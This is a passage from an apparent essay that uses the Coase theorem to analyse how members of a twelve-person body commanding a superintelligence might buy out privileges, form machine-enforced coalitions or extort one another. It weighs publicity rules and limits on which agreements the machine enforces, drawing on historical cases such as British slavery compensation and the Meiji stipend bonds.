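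### Victims who cannot pay and holders who will not sell

People can lose 40 from a privilege without having 40 to offer its holder. Suppose a member insists on banning a medical treatment, which harms sick people outside the body who own nothing. They could not raise even 11, so the ban would stay. By the standard of the Coase theorem, the ban would not be inefficient, because no available trade would leave both sides better off. Krier accepts that the outcome depends on which rights people start with, and calls the allocation of those rights a constitutional choice.

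An 1833 act abolished slavery in most of the British Empire and provided £20 million to compensate slaveholders. The people they had enslaved received nothing and could never have raised that sum to buy their own freedom. The deal happened partly because many people in Britain had come to think slavery was wrong. People outside a body that commands superintelligence would likewise need some of its members to care enough about them to pay on their behalf.

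The holder might also be hard to compensate. Members would already have all the ordinary goods they wanted, so the others might have to offer a vote, a title or priority in using computing power. Buying out the coast veto by letting its holder use the machine first would replace one privilege with another, but it might still be worthwhile, for example if the new privilege ended after ten years.

Some members would not sell at any price the others could afford. If a member values the veto at 50 because they think the coast is sacred, no deal is possible, and the theorem implies that the veto should stay. Buy-outs would therefore work best on privileges that members keep mainly for advantage, and worst on the deep attachments that are most likely to block change for centuries.

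### The same tools in the hands of a coalition

Forethought, a research organisation, expects near-term AI to help groups find mutually beneficial deals and "hold each other to account", which is also the help a cartel needs. Holcombe argues that elites already get their way because they can negotiate with one another more easily than other people can. They agree on policies that benefit themselves, often at the expense of those who cannot join in. Members with a superintelligence could negotiate with one another more easily than any past elite.

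Machine-enforced contracts would make blocs much more stable. In an earlier example, six members expected 10 each from voting together, and a proposer could break the bloc by offering one of them 20. If the six had a contract that let the machine take 15 from any defector, the defector would keep only 5. The proposer would have to offer more than 25, and the bloc could respond by raising the penalty.

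Secrecy would also become easier. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that owners would not raise their prices. A bloc could buy votes similarly, using agents to approach members one at a time, and the others might learn of it only when they lost. Secret ballots normally discourage vote-buying because the buyer can't check how anyone voted, but a machine that both counted the votes and enforced the contracts could check whether members had voted as agreed.

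Better bargaining could also make exploitation less wasteful without stopping it. In the earlier transfer, seven members took 60 from the other five and wasted a third of it. If bargaining were easy, the five could offer 50 to be left alone. The seven would then get 50 instead of 40, and the five would lose 50 instead of 60. This is a success by the standard of the Coase theorem because nothing is wasted. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI agents in markets might lead to "merely rent-redistributive outcomes", and this would be an extreme case.

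### Paying people to stop obstructing

The seven could make the same threat again the next year. Medema (2016) describes how critics in the 1970s objected that the theorem allowed extortion. If neighbours pay a factory to produce less smoke, its owner has a reason to threaten to produce more. A related objection was that such payments attract new factories to the area.

A commanding body that became known for generous buy-outs would have the same problem. Suppose a member can obtain a new veto through minor vote trades that take 3 units of effort. The veto is worth nothing to the member but would do 40 units of harm to the other eleven. If they buy it out for 20, the member gains 17. But if all twelve do this every year, each receives 20, pays 20 towards the other buy-outs, and ends up 3 worse off. Together they lose 36 a year creating and removing vetoes.

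The body could announce that it would pay only for privileges that already existed on a certain date. But once a new veto was blocking something worth 40, the members would be tempted to pay 20 to remove it, just as they would be to rescue a failing district. A standing order never to pay for new privileges would help, provided a majority could not repeal it whenever a payment looked worthwhile.

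In 1876, Japan's Meiji government forced former warriors to exchange their hereditary stipends for government bonds, which left no stipends for anyone to claim or sell later. Inflation then reduced the value of the bonds, and some of the warriors joined a rebellion in 1877. Members of a body that commands a superintelligence would have less reason to fear rebellion if they forced a sale, but they could therefore also set the price close to zero, which would make the buy-out a confiscation.

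### Which agreements the machine should enforce

These tools favor coalitions, because seven members can form a pact by themselves, while a voluntary buy-out also needs the seller's consent. If members could make secret, permanent contracts with the machine's help, they would probably create privileges faster than they could buy them out. That could change if the machine enforced only some kinds of agreement.

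If the superintelligence served only the body as a whole, six members could not order it to punish defectors from their pact, because six votes are not a majority. Seven members could, by passing the pact as an official order. This restriction would hardly affect buy-outs that the body paid for, since those need a majority anyway.

If each member instead had a personal agent, as Krier proposes for citizens, any two members could make an enforceable deal, whether useful or corrupt. Krier relies on competing providers to keep agents loyal and on the state to enforce contracts. A commanding body would have no competing provider, and it would be the state. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog objects that people with more powerful agents could cheat any payment system. Giving all members equal access to the same superintelligence would largely solve this problem inside the body,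 but it would not protect outsiders with weaker agents or none.

A publicity rule would be more selective. The machine could refuse to enforce any agreement that it had not shown to all twelve members. This would barely hinder honest buy-outs, but members of a secret pact would again have to trust each other. A bloc of seven could still publish its pact, but the other five would then know how much they had to offer to break it. In the transfer example, each of the seven gains about 5.7. An offer of 21 would exceed that gain plus a penalty of 15, and the five would pay it to avoid losing 60. The seven could respond by setting the penalty at 55, so the rule would also need a limit on penalties. Refusing to enforce any promise about how a member will vote might work even better.

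Whether agreements should bind successors is harder to settle. Unless a buy-out binds them, the next person to hold the seat could ask for the veto back and sell it again. But if every agreement binds successors, a corrupt pact can outlast everyone who made it. The body could try to treat the two differently by indefinitely enforcing agreements that remove a privilege, and ending agreements that create one when any signatory leaves.

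Members would then have a reason to describe every new privilege as the removal of an old one. The coast's guardian could say that a building ban removes the builders' privilege of spoiling the view, while the builders could say that it creates a privilege for the guardian. The machine would have to choose between these descriptions to determine whether to enforce the ban for one career or for centuries.
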